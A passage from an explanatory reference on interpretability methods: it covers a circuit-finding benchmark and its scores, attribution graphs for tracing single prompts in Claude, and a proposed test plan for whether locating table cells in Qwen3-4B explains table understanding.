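- answering multiple-choice science questions from school tests, in an easy and a hard set

The first two were already popular, and the researchers chose the others because hardly anyone had studied them in this way. One part of the benchmark also includes questions about a city's country, continent and language.

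One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness f is from 1, the full model's value, and combines the results for circuits of many sizes:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. A perfect method scores 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. EAP-IG, one of the two gradient-based methods that Li and Subramani used, had the best average score. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.01 on indirect objects and less than 0.005 on arithmetic, but 0.14 on colour questions, 0.11 on easy science questions and 0.22 on hard ones. Its circuits in Llama were less faithful on the less familiar tasks, but the difference was small in Gemma 2 2B.

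A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the method found a small circuit. Half of the range of k covers circuits with more than half of the connections. A method whose circuits failed completely with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections and worked perfectly with more would still score about 0.1.

The right circuit is known for only one of the five models, a network that the researchers trained to implement a chosen circuit for identifying indirect objects. For this model, they could measure how often a method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method did so 81 per cent of the time. Patching each connection individually did so only 28 per cent of the time, worse than the random ranking's 44 per cent, although the same method found very faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small. Individual patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, which the researchers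 suggest may have lowered its score. Even so, its success in GPT-2 Small did not guarantee that it would find the right connections in another model.

The other half of the benchmark starts with a proposed explanation and tests methods for finding its variables inside the model. In an addition task, for example, the proposed variable records whether to carry a 1. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

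The best method made Llama's answers match such predictions 65 per cent of the time at its best layer, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Either these models don't use such a variable or the methods failed to find it. By contrast, the best match for the position of the right answer in colour questions was over 90 per cent in both models. On most tasks, features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the model's original activations.

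*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on this benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables. Combining the scores of several methods improved the circuits, as did removing connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. The published scores for the new circuit methods don't cover the hard science questions.

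The second half of the benchmark would suit the cell-location task, because the proposed column number is also a variable that researchers can copy between prompts. But a shared benchmark mainly shows which methods work on its tasks, so it would still be unclear whether finding cells is a good proxy for understanding tables.

### Starting from a single prompt

Researchers can also trace how a model continues one particular prompt, without defining a task first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a computation influence each other and the answer. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from this method. Once researchers have trained the features that imitate the model's MLP blocks, they take three steps for each prompt:

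1. Add a correction for everything the features miss, and keep the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the model's exactly.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the parts that matter least.
3. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

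This approach can reveal steps that nobody would have thought to build a task around. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, for instance, features for possible rhyming words were often active before it began the second line. But a graph describes one prompt, so researchers need further experiments to test whether the mechanism is general.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They published mainly successful cases, and say that even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The selection effect that favours convenient tasks therefore also applies to prompts, but readers can use the rough success rate to help allow for it.

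The features also reproduce the model imperfectly. Without the corrections, the largest set that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on 50 per cent of test prompts, all of which the model got right without being very confident. Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group the features by hand.

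For cell location, the fixed attention patterns are the biggest problem. A graph could show that the value 82 travelled from a cell to the answer, but not why the model attended to that cell rather than its neighbour, which is most of what the table study tries to explain.

### A test plan for cell location

The following plan, which is this reference's own proposal, uses predictions, harder tasks and controls to test whether cell location is a good proxy for table understanding. Researchers would run it on Qwen3-4B first. Before each step, they would write down which results would count against the proxy.

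**Predict the answers to harder questions.** Suppose the model sees this table:

```
name | spring | summer | autumn
Alice | 82 | 45 | 70
Ben | 67 | 58 | 91
```

The correct answer to the question is 103, the sum of Alice's and Ben's summer scores. If the model counts bars to find the scores before adding them, an extra bar just before Alice's 82 should make it use 82 as her summer score and answer 140. Moving the internal representation of the "summer" header one column to the right should make it add the autumn scores and answer 161. Since a one-column shift had only a weak effect in the original study, the real experiment should use wider tables and larger shifts.

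The model should answer directly and get most of the unaltered sums right. If it writes out 45 and 58 first, it is doing two ordinary lookups, and the test mostly repeats the original result. It would count against the proxy if the changes caused more errors but produced the predicted answers no more often than random characters or random vectors did. In that case, the model might find cells differently when it has to add them.

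Researchers should repeat the test with commas and HTML tags instead of bars, with the question before and after the table, and with different numbers of columns. They should also try a format that puts each value beside its column name, such as "Alice: spring 82, summer 45, autumn 70". The model doesn't need to count columns in that format, so shifting its column count should have little effect.

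The original 500 tables include only about 29 for each number of columns, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 500 tables for each number of columns, the margin would be about 4 points. The tables are generated automatically, so making more takes little effort.

If the predicted errors appeared only with bars, or only in tables with fewer than ten columns, the explanation would not apply to tables in general. If shifting the count changed answers just as much when every value had its column name beside it, the vector would probably be changing something other than the column count.

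Researchers can remove the 20 row heads while the model answers table questions and while it does two unrelated tasks, finding Alice's score in an ordinary paragraph and adding two numbers given in the question. They should compare the damage with that from removing many random sets of heads in the same layers, and they should try replacing the heads' outputs with averages as well as with zeros.

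| Where removing the heads does unusual damage | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Table questions only | The heads are specific to tables |
| Tables and paragraphs | The heads retrieve information from any text |
| All three tasks | The model needs the heads for general processing |

The last result would count most strongly against the proxy, because the collapse in table accuracy would no longer be good evidence that the heads match row names. If the heads retrieved information from any text, cell location could still help explain how models answer table questions, but we would learn less from it about what is special about tables.

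**Trace the errors on real questions.** Researchers should give the model ordinary questions about real tables in three versions. The first is the original question. The second also names the row and column of every cell needed for the answer, and the third gives the values of those cells as well. If the accuracies are a, b and c, then

share of errors from mislocated cells = (c − b) / (1 − a)

Naming the cells removes the need to work out which ones matter, and giving their values also removes the need to find them. Suppose Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the WTQ questions rose from the 52 per cent that *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* reports to 68 per cent with the cells named and 76 per cent with their values given. Of the 48 percentage points lost on the original questions, 16 would come from choosing the wrong cells, 8 from failing to find the right ones, and 24 from other causes.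 Failing to find the right cells would then account for about 17 per cent of the errors.

The calculation is approximate, because a hint can also help or distract the model in other ways. Adding hints about irrelevant cells would show how large this effect is. Some questions require a whole column, and a hint that lists all its values nearly rewrites the table. Leaving those questions out would be easier, but would probably overstate the importance of finding single cells.

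If only a small share of errors came from mislocated cells, that would count against using cell location to explain why models fail at table questions. Finding cells could still matter, because a model that always found the right cell would make no such errors, however much it relied on finding it. Researchers should therefore also shift the column count on questions that the model answers correctly. If few errors came from mislocated cells and few correct answers changed as predicted, there would be little reason to treat cell location as a proxy for understanding tables.
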